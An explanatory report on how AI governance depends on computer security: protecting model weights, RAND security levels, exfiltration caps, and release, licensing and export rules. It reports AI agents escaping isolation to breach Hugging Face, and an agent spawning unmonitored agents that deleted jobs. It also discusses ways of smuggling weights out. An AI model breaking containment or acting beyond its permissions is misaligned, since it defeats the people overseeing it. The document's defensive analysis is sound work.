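# How AI Governance Depends on Computer Security

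## What it means for a safeguard to depend on computer security

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls meant to limit the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Much of it relies on computers. A developer enforces its terms of use on its own servers, a government agency keeps developers' reports in a database, and some proposed treaties would use chips or sensors to provide evidence that a country is complying. Any of these measures can fail if someone breaks into the machines it relies on, even when the rule behind it is sound.

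A rule about who may use a model is a simple case. Suppose a government allows a developer to offer a model with advanced knowledge of biology only to laboratories that the developer has vetted. The developer can enforce this while the model stays on its servers, because it can check each customer's identity, record the requests and close an account after misuse. But anyone who has the *model weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer, so a thief who copies them avoids all of these controls. The rule is still law, and honest laboratories still follow it, but it no longer controls who uses the model.

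Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines information security as protection from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Security engineers usually group these harms under three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only the right people can read something, and a developer loses it when a spy copies its model weights. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered data or programs without permission. A company violates it by editing its chips' logs to make one large training run look like several small ones. *Availability* means that a system works when someone needs it. An attacker can remove it by flooding a regulator's reporting website with traffic on the day of a serious AI accident. Few safeguards need all three properties equally.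 An agency could publish its list of licensed data centers with little harm, provided that nobody can tamper with the entries.

### A safeguard as a chain

A governance mechanism connects a fact to a consequence. Somebody measures the fact, somebody reports the measurement, the recipient believes the report, and somebody acts on it. For example, a law might require a company to tell a regulator when it trains a model with more than a set amount of *compute* (processing power, which regulators count in arithmetic operations or in chips), and allow the regulator to then demand safety tests.

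Every step depends on computers. Software in the data center counts the chips' operations, and whoever controls that software can change the count. The report then crosses a network to the regulator's database, where an intruder might read, delete or replace it. Before trusting the report, the regulator must verify that it came from the company and from the machines the company names, which in practice requires a cryptographic check. An attacker could also block or forge the regulator's order to a cloud provider to cut off a customer. A failure at any one step is enough to defeat the mechanism, so even perfect encryption between company and regulator doesn't help if the count was false from the start.

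Some steps in a safeguard can rely on people and physical objects instead of computers. An employee can tell the regulator about a hidden training run, an inspector can read an electricity meter, and a court can impose a fine. A safeguard therefore depends on computer security to the extent that its steps would stop working if an attacker controlled the computers.

### Attackers and their costs

The familiar attacker is an outside thief or spy. Ladish and Heim judged that protecting a modern AI project from ordinary criminals is difficult but not extraordinarily so, while protecting it from a state is extremely difficult. Their examples show how widely attackers' abilities vary. States paid millions of dollars for Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group that could take full control of an iPhone without its owner doing anything. The people who took over the Twitter accounts of Elon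 Musk and Bill Gates in 2020 were probably teenagers, and they got in by manipulating a few employees into giving up their credentials.

The regulated party can be an attacker too, and one that is harder to defend against, because ordinary computer security assumes that a machine's owner wants it to be secure. A company or government that wants to hide a training run owns the computers that hold the evidence. It has the passwords, can open the hardware, and can take as long as it likes.

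An AI system acting against its operator's wishes is the newest of the three. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the breach took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. Such an attacker starts inside the defenses, on hardware its operator pays for.

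How well a defender can hold out against an attacker depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is what an attacker of a given strength must spend to get in, relative to what the defender must spend to prevent it. *Offense dominance* means that a capable attacker usually gets in, whatever the defender can reasonably spend. A server that is safe from a criminal gang may still be vulnerable to an intelligence agency. A $5 million intrusion makes no sense for a gang that hopes for a $1 million ransom, but it is cheap for a state that values the stolen model at $1 billion. Even if the defender raised the cost of intrusion tenfold, the state would still have reason to attack. "Unbroken" is thus a matter of degree, and the word means little without specifying against whom and for how long. RAND, a US research institute, accordingly rates the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the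 strength of the attacker it can stop.

An attacker's strength also changes with the tools available. Anthropic's *attack navigator*, a study of how people misuse generally available models, found that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Orchestration is roughly the ability to organize tools and agents into a working operation.

### Keys, signatures and roots of trust

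A regulator in one country cannot watch a chip in another, so it has to rely on messages, and it uses digital signatures to check which ones are genuine. A *signing key* is a secret number. Its owner combines it with a message in a calculation to produce a signature, which is sent with the message. Anyone with the matching public number can check the signature, but cannot feasibly work out the secret number from the public one. If one character of the message changes, the check fails.

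A valid signature shows that someone who had the key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false, as when a company signs a report containing a doctored count. The signer may also have stolen the key, and signatures made with a stolen key are indistinguishable from the owner's. Finally, a flaw in the underlying mathematics could let someone forge signatures without the key.

The recipient must also know whose public number it has. Usually an authority vouches for the number in a certificate signed with the authority's own key, and a higher authority may vouch for that key. This chain must end at a *root of trust*, the key or component on which all other checks in a system rest and which nothing else checks. In a chip, it is often a secret that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay, who had worked at two of the biggest US technology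 firms, wrote that both explicitly trusted the processor makers AMD and Intel not to be compromised, even though both firms ran their own low-level software on most hardware and evaluated finished machines themselves.

When a key leaks, its owner can *revoke* it, or declare it invalid, so that recipients refuse whatever it signed. This works well for a key near the bottom of the hierarchy. Revoking a root key is much harder, because no higher key can sign the announcement and because a secret built into a chip may stay there until someone replaces the chip.

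### How failures combine

Safeguards usually have several parts, and how they fit together matters as much as the quality of each. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safeguards.

Suppose that a mechanism works only if six parts all hold: say, a sensor, its software, a key, a network, a database and the regulator's own office. Each part has a 0.9 chance of lasting the year unbroken, and the failures are independent. The chance that all six last the year is

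0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

Although each part looks dependable, the mechanism as a whole fails almost every other year. For the whole mechanism to have a 0.9 probability of working through a year, each part would need a probability of about 0.983, so its yearly risk of failure would have to fall from 10 percent to under 2 percent.

Redundant checks make a safeguard stronger because a violator has to escape all of them. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so together they catch 87.5 percent. This calculation assumes the checks are independent. Suppose instead that all three run on the same model of chip, and that one flaw in the chip disables all of them a fifth of the time. The checks then catch 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70, or 70 percent. A fourth check of the same kind would raise the figure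 to 75 percent, but no number of further checks could raise it above 80 percent. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one fault or attack defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

A shared weakness does less harm when every part is essential than when the parts are redundant. If the six parts in the earlier example could only fail together, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9 instead of 0.53. So a designer has good reason to use different suppliers for redundant checks, but less reason to add variety along a single chain. Attackers look for the weakest part and try it first, rather than striking at random, so an average over all parts is a poor guide to what will happen.

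The way a safeguard fails, including whether anyone notices, can matter more for governance than its probability of failure. Suppose a monitoring system fails once a year and its operator repairs it on discovery. If the *dwell time* (the time between an intrusion and its discovery) is one week, the system works for about 98 percent of the year, but if it is six months, the system works for only half the year and the regulator believes false reports for the other half. Designers therefore often settle for *tamper-evident* equipment, on which interference leaves a trace even if nothing prevents it.

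It also matters whether the failure is partial or total. A forged report from one data center hides only that data center, but a stolen root key may let its holder forge reports from every device that relies on it. Finally, it matters whether anyone can repair the damage. An agency can restore an altered database from a backup and a company can revoke an ordinary key, but nobody can recall a file that a thief has copied. Theft of model weights is bad on all three counts, because the owner may not notice a copy that leaves the original in place, the thief gets the whole model, and nobody can take the copy back.

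### Attack and defense in late 2026

All of these probabilities depend on how strong attackers are, which was changing quickly in 2026. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organizations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers pairing software originally meant for security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools were fast, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale. They exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily, though the NCSC warned that future versions might prioritize stealth. The agency added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

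That last finding is reassuring for an organization that follows good practice everywhere, but less so for a mechanism with six parts in the hands of several companies and agencies, where one forgotten password may be enough to let an attacker in. The NCSC noted that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. A week later, the agency gave a more urgent assessment. On December 1, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it reported that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests, one with no deliberately planted flaw. That result shows what the models can do, but gives little evidence of how often anyone uses them this way against real targets.

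Defenders and attackers search the same code, so counts of software flaws reflect the work of both. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by November 13. Another tally had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the rise to searches with AI. Attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's flaws, or about 1.4 percent, a share that had stayed stable.

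A stable share of exploited flaws is not good news when the total doubles, because the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Other counts show a smaller rise in exploited flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Cisco Talos figures showing 105 percent more published flaws than a year earlier and 37 percent more additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. The share itself is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because more organizations may now issue the official identifiers, which would increase the total without any change in the software.

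Attackers are exploiting security flaws faster, which leaves defenders less time to react. VulnCheck's median time from publication of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two figures are so far apart that they must describe different sets of flaws. In the worst cases, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives federal agencies three days to install a fix, which is well within VulnCheck's median but longer than the adviser's 24-hour average.

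*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports a finding by Google's threat researchers that the growth in exploitation came mainly from attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks, not from a flood of *zero-days*, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study published fixes and identify the flaws they repaired. This matters particularly for governance equipment. An office can update its laptops overnight, but a sealed instrument at a treaty site, or a chip in a country that does not want the update, may keep a publicly known flaw for months.

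AI developers put more weight on the benefits to defense. OpenAI described the present as a "defender's window," a brief period in which AI gives defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, defenders have this advantage because they can let AI agents work directly on their own source code, and because they can use the newest models while attackers rely on open ones that are some way behind. The page illustrates the window with a chart of rising curves, but states that the curves are neither measurements nor forecasts. OpenAI also sells the kind of model it urges defenders to adopt.

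Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that AI was allowing people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. At that point, as Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses were not yet mature enough to rely on. After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix.

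The argument for a window in which defenders are ahead also depends on computer security. Defenders stay ahead only while attackers lack the newest models, which requires developers to keep the weights secret.

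## Protecting model weights from theft

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from a RAND (2024) framework that matches each level of protection to a class of attacker. RAND built it around weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief would pay none of that. To use the stolen weights, the thief would need only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

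Weights are also easier to defend than most of a developer's secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers have to know it. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the file, since customers and most staff can use the model through an interface that doesn't expose them. Even so, RAND counted one case, or perhaps two, in which a leading model had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

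### Attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and published work to compile 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting at the weights. These include tricking an employee into giving up a password, bribing staff, tampering with hardware before delivery and breaking into the building. RAND listed a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public.

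The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND describes the classes by the people, time and money behind a typical operation. The scores are rough averages of informed opinion rather than measured success rates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

| Class of attacker | Typical operation | Budget | Level that should stop it |
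|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable state agencies, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

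The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and the steps between them are uneven. The budget rises tenfold from the third class to the fourth and a hundredfold from the fourth to the fifth. The last two classes differ both in skill and in how much a state wants the model. The same agency could run a standard operation against one developer and a top-priority one against another, so a developer whose models become more valuable may face a stronger attack even if no foreign agency has become more capable.

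RAND's security levels describe only protection against theft. They don't cover sabotage of a model, what to do after a theft, or misuse by paying customers, so a company at SL5 could still sell its model to someone who would misuse it.

### Where the leading developers stand

The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3," well below what they would need against a state like China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers,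 Security Reviews Warn*).

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, since an outsider cannot see most of a company's controls and could easily rate the company half a level too low or too high. But the objection has little bearing on whether Anthropic could stop a state, because Anthropic had already answered that question itself.

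It did so in August, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company protects its most capable models under its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, says ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders (roughly, people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights) and states that use new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer could stop these attackers. RAND's third class includes insiders, so "at or just below level 3" roughly fits Anthropic's own description.

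Anthropic's appendix on weight security lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, machines run only approved programs, staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and data can leave only at a limited rate. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten from the public version and did not identify which six. It has reason not to publish its weaknesses, but without the caveats outsiders cannot tell how well the controls protect the weights.

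Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. They are used in a growing number of data centers, and some of the owners are better at security than others. Attackers' tools are improving faster than defenses. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to get at a model's abilities in other ways, for example by checking customers' identities or hindering *distillation* (training another model on the model's outputs).

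Anthropic itself recommends that the industry do better than this. Its safety policy includes RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for all developers, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more," as quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Both companies have begun recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

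### Slowing the file down

Of the ten controls, the limit on outgoing data takes the most advantage of the large size of model weights. Anthropic introduced it with the first ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The limit is meant to make copying such a large file slow enough for someone to notice the theft.

A file of *S* bytes that leaves at *r* bytes per second takes *S*/*r* seconds. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes. At 10 megabytes per second, the time is

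10¹² / 10⁷ = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours.

At 100 kilobytes per second, it is

10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

How much a cap helps depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose, for illustration, that staff have a 2 percent chance each day of spotting a transfer. A thief who needs 28 hours then has about a 98 percent chance of finishing unseen, while one who needs 116 days has about a 10 percent chance (0.98¹¹⁶). If the daily chance of detection is only 0.2 percent, the slower thief still succeeds about 79 percent of the time. Without monitoring, a cap only delays the theft, although even a delay has some value when a model goes out of date within months.

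The calculation also assumes that the file stays the same size, but a thief may accept a less precise copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would take 231 days to transfer at the slower speed. Rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte shrinks the file to half a terabyte and cuts the time to 58 days, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse.

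A second assumption is that the thief has only one way to get the file out. If ten data centers hold the same model and each has its own cap of 100 kilobytes per second, an intruder in all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 12 days. This is one reason Anthropic's growing number of sites matters. Someone who walks out with a storage drive avoids the cap, so the sites also need guards and locks.

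The cap must also hold after an attacker breaks in. If it is a setting on the server that holds the weights, anyone who takes over the server can change it. RAND therefore recommended physical limits on bandwidth, built into the connection between the machines with the weights and the outside world, as an early step toward SL5. The developer needs an exception for its own transfers, such as copying the model to a new data center, and an attacker will try to use that exception. The rule that two people must approve access is supposed to prevent this.

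A cap on outgoing data must be high enough to let a popular model's answers through, and a thief could hide stolen data among those answers. Suppose the answers add up to 10 megabytes per second and the thief disguises stolen data as 1 percent of them. At 100 kilobytes per second, the terabyte of weights would leave in the same 116 days, and total traffic would never exceed what the developer expects. The developer could counter this by checking that each answer really came from the model. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that does this on live traffic, and that it now signs all the tokens moving through its internal systems. The signatures had caught one rare and harmless glitch. If the check works at full scale, it should leave much less room for hidden data.

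A cap on how fast data can leave the network only helps if someone notices the theft before the copy is complete, and Anthropic's record on detection is mixed. In April 2026, contractors at its data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several models, including one that was not on general release. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that model had been within reach for about two weeks. The contractors never had access to the weights. If they had been copying a one-terabyte file of weights, they could have finished in two weeks at about 830 kilobytes per second. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would have prevented that, but a cap of 10 megabytes per second would not.

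Another incident in the same report casts more doubt on the detection argument. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake, a disruption that copying a file would not cause. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

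### What level 5 would take

The measures at SL3 are mostly stricter versions of what careful companies already do, while SL5 requires different buildings, hardware and ways of working. RAND's 2024 recommendations included physical bandwidth limits, completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that holds the weights and outputs only the model's answers.

Much of this takes years to arrange. The first revision of a standard for SL5, released in 2026, deals mainly with the parts that take longest: constructing facilities, buying hardware and building an organization that can run them. A developer that wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029 would have to start now. Some of the standard's requirements, such as screening staff for links to foreign intelligence, only approximate what governments can do, because private companies may lack adequate means of their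 own. According to Mehta, Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist knowledge with the companies.

The most concrete design so far is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes a facility used only for *inference*, or running a finished model to answer requests. The system is divided into strictly separated parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the next. The parts are connected by *data diodes*, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Requests and answers travel over separate one-way links, so engineers can restrict each flow independently. For the most critical components, RAND proposes *formal methods*, which are mathematical proofs that a design behaves as its specification requires. These components do as little as possible, to keep the proofs manageable. Such proofs rule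 out whole classes of software flaws, but not attacks that bypass the software, such as bribing a guard.

RAND believes these centers could be built today with proven technology. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim is still untested in practice. The centers would operate under severe restrictions, with limited outside connections, fixed software, and very few people allowed near the machines. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

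They also protect a model only once it is finished. Before that, its weights sit in a research cluster where many people train, modify and test it, and where the software has to keep changing. A thief would presumably target that cluster. An inference center built to SL5 adds little protection if another copy of the same weights remains in a cluster at SL3, so a developer would have to secure the research network too, or delete every copy outside the secure building and stop working on them.

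Isolation slows work most on the research network, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the productivity loss, though it had put little effort into the corresponding physical security. It planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon. Its update included no figure for the productivity loss.

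Anthropic thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Stealing such a model would justify a top-priority operation by almost any state. Yet Anthropic's target for completing most of a broad list of security improvements is July 2027, and those improvements are for general hardening, not SL5. On these dates, the most valuable models would for some time, possibly a year or more, have protection designed to stop criminals rather than states.

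### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

Some people doubt that better planning would help. They think that nobody can protect AI systems from a sophisticated state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, half-jokingly calls them "security doomers." In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he disagrees with them but sets out their case with some sympathy.

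The attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. States also have enormous resources. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the budget of RAND's fifth class of attacker. It succeeded even though Iran had taken very serious steps to protect the plant. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told the *New York Times* in December 2026 that suspected Chinese hackers had breached sensitive CIA and FBI networks, though Reuters could not verify the report. If intelligence agencies cannot protect their own networks, a company whose employees resent having to use a work phone seems unlikely to do better.

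The pessimists also argue that strict security would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. When Brundage wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival, would be untenable for any company that adopted it alone. Some traditional measures, such as requiring everyone to have a security clearance, would be worse still. American developers depend on many foreign citizens, and losing them could destroy the lead that the security was supposed to protect.

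Brundage accepts most of this but replies that it concerns the wrong target. He wants to protect the weights of the few most capable models. He does not expect companies to keep their research ideas secret, because anyone can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence. Weights are huge, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even among researchers. A data center could therefore let people use a model in many ways through channels that carry only approved kinds of data, up to a daily limit, while requiring several people to approve any transfer of the weights. He calls this far from trivial, but writes that he has "yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible."

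As evidence that security sometimes works, he notes that nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, and that owners routinely protect the secret keys behind encrypted web traffic, which would be worth billions to a thief. He argues that governments and companies could share the cost of developing better tools, as nuclear powers have helped each other secure their stockpiles. He particularly wants investment in *confidential computing*, which uses chips that keep data encrypted even from whoever controls the machine. He says the versions available when he wrote could not handle full-size models and had not undergone enough serious testing.

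The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Both expect a top-priority operation to succeed against today's companies, and both expect ordinary office networks to be breached. The pessimists' best-known examples are also weaker evidence about weight theft than they seem. Stuxnet only had to bring a small program into the plant, so a cap on outgoing data would not have hindered it. Attackers did copy the personnel records out in bulk, but from an ordinary government network with many users.

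Brundage's comparisons have a similar weakness. A nuclear warhead stays in storage, and the most important cryptographic keys are a few hundred bytes long, are rarely used and fit inside a single guarded device. Model weights must be spread across many chips that process strangers' requests all day. His argument is therefore convincing for a finished model in a building like the one RAND has designed, but much less convincing for a model that hundreds of researchers are still changing.

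The most useful evidence would come from an attack on a real facility. Brundage wants repeated, highly resourced penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to get the weights out. If a security firm with a few million dollars fails, that is only weak evidence that an agency with a thousand specialists would fail too, and only a handful of governments could supply a team that strong. Even if ten independent attempts at full strength all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence), because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A single success would be more informative, especially if it exploited something basic to the design rather than a flaw that engineers could fix in a week.

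Measuring how much an isolated network slows researchers would settle more of the argument about the burden of isolation. A developer could probably accept a 5 percent slowdown even if its rivals avoided it, but Brundage's account implies that no company would accept a 50 percent slowdown unless its rivals had to do the same, which would require regulation. Anthropic could provide these figures from its prototypes, if it publishes them.

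News of a theft might settle less than one would expect. Neither side would be surprised if a state stole weights from a developer at SL3, and only a theft from a facility built to SL5 would count heavily against Brundage's position. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

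## Release, licensing and export rules that assume weights stay secret

Most rules for advanced AI place duties on the company that developed the model, such as testing it, limiting who can use it, keeping it out of certain countries or withdrawing it. Those duties control the model only while nobody else can run it.

### Staged release and company safety frameworks

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for general release can withhold it or offer it first to customers it has vetted. In June 2026 the US government imposed such limits. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the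 license requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce dropped the license requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic (MLex, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, but it complied. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Fable 5 alone had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could cut them off because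 they all reached the model through servers and accounts it could close, whereas nobody could have switched off a stolen copy.

In their safety frameworks, developers promise certain protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and they explicitly include keeping its weights secret. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it combined measures against misuse by customers with measures against theft of the weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required both kinds of protection for a model with "High" capability. Both are needed because filters don't stop someone who runs stolen weights.

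These conditions concern the developer's controls, and a developer can meet them even if the weights have already leaked. Anthropic would not necessarily have broken its own policy if the weights were stolen by an attacker that ASL-3 does not require it to stop, such as a well-equipped state. A stricter framework could require protection against everyone likely to want the model. But Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop the attackers ASL-3 excludes. If so, a developer that adopted the stricter condition could not release its best models.

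A security condition that applies only at deployment also starts too late. The weights exist from the end of training, often well before release, and a thief can steal them before the launch.

### Licensing and testing before release

Under a licensing law, a developer would need a government's permission to release a model, probably after tests. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. The US arrangement in 2026 was voluntary. A June 2 executive order created a way for developers and the government to cooperate on releases, and Forkast reported an August 1 deadline for the resulting framework.

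Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal *jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected someone eventually would, so it added monitoring to catch successful attacks and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate them.

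A stolen copy of the weights runs without the developer's monitoring and stored records. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The testers' results are therefore much weaker evidence about a stolen copy than about the service Anthropic sells. A licensing agency that took theft seriously would ask for a second set of tests on the model alone, with its refusals trained away, and would weigh those results by the chance of theft.

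Testing before release also assumes that the developer runs the same model the agency tested. This assumption can fail even if the weights stay secret. After the test, the developer might retrain the model, loosen a filter or connect it to new tools, or an intruder might replace the weights file. The agency could record a *hash* of the approved weights, a short number calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. But a dishonest developer could keep the approved file, calculate the right hash from it whenever the agency asked, and serve customers a different model. To rule that out, the agency needs evidence from the machines that run the model.

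### Export control of weights

The United States has tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes it as the first US export restriction on model weights. Its new category, 4E091, covered *closed-weight* models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. The rule also covered certain weights produced abroad, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

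Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although its requirements no longer functioned in practice. BIS rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adding that nobody had ever enforced it. The rescission also removed category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS now focuses on computing power instead, and the November rule restricts how much of it foreign data centers may provide to Chinese companies.

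Since then the United States has had no standing export control written for weights, though the June order suggests that the government might still try to control a model by other means. Mayer Brown called the order novel because Commerce treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and because it treated remote access as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A new licensing rule for weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

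### A theft one week after approval

Suppose all four kinds of rule apply to one model. A government approves the model's release, and a week later a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights without anyone noticing.

| Rule | Duties that still bind | What loses its object |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer vets customers, who must keep to their contracts | Keeping the model from the thief and anyone the thief supplies |
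| Company framework | The developer maintains its filters and its security | Protecting this model's weights, though not the next model's |
| Licensing and testing | The developer reports changes and obeys a recall | The recall, and the safety tests as evidence about the copy |
| Export control | The developer and lawful recipients need licenses to transfer the weights | Denying the model to the thief's country |

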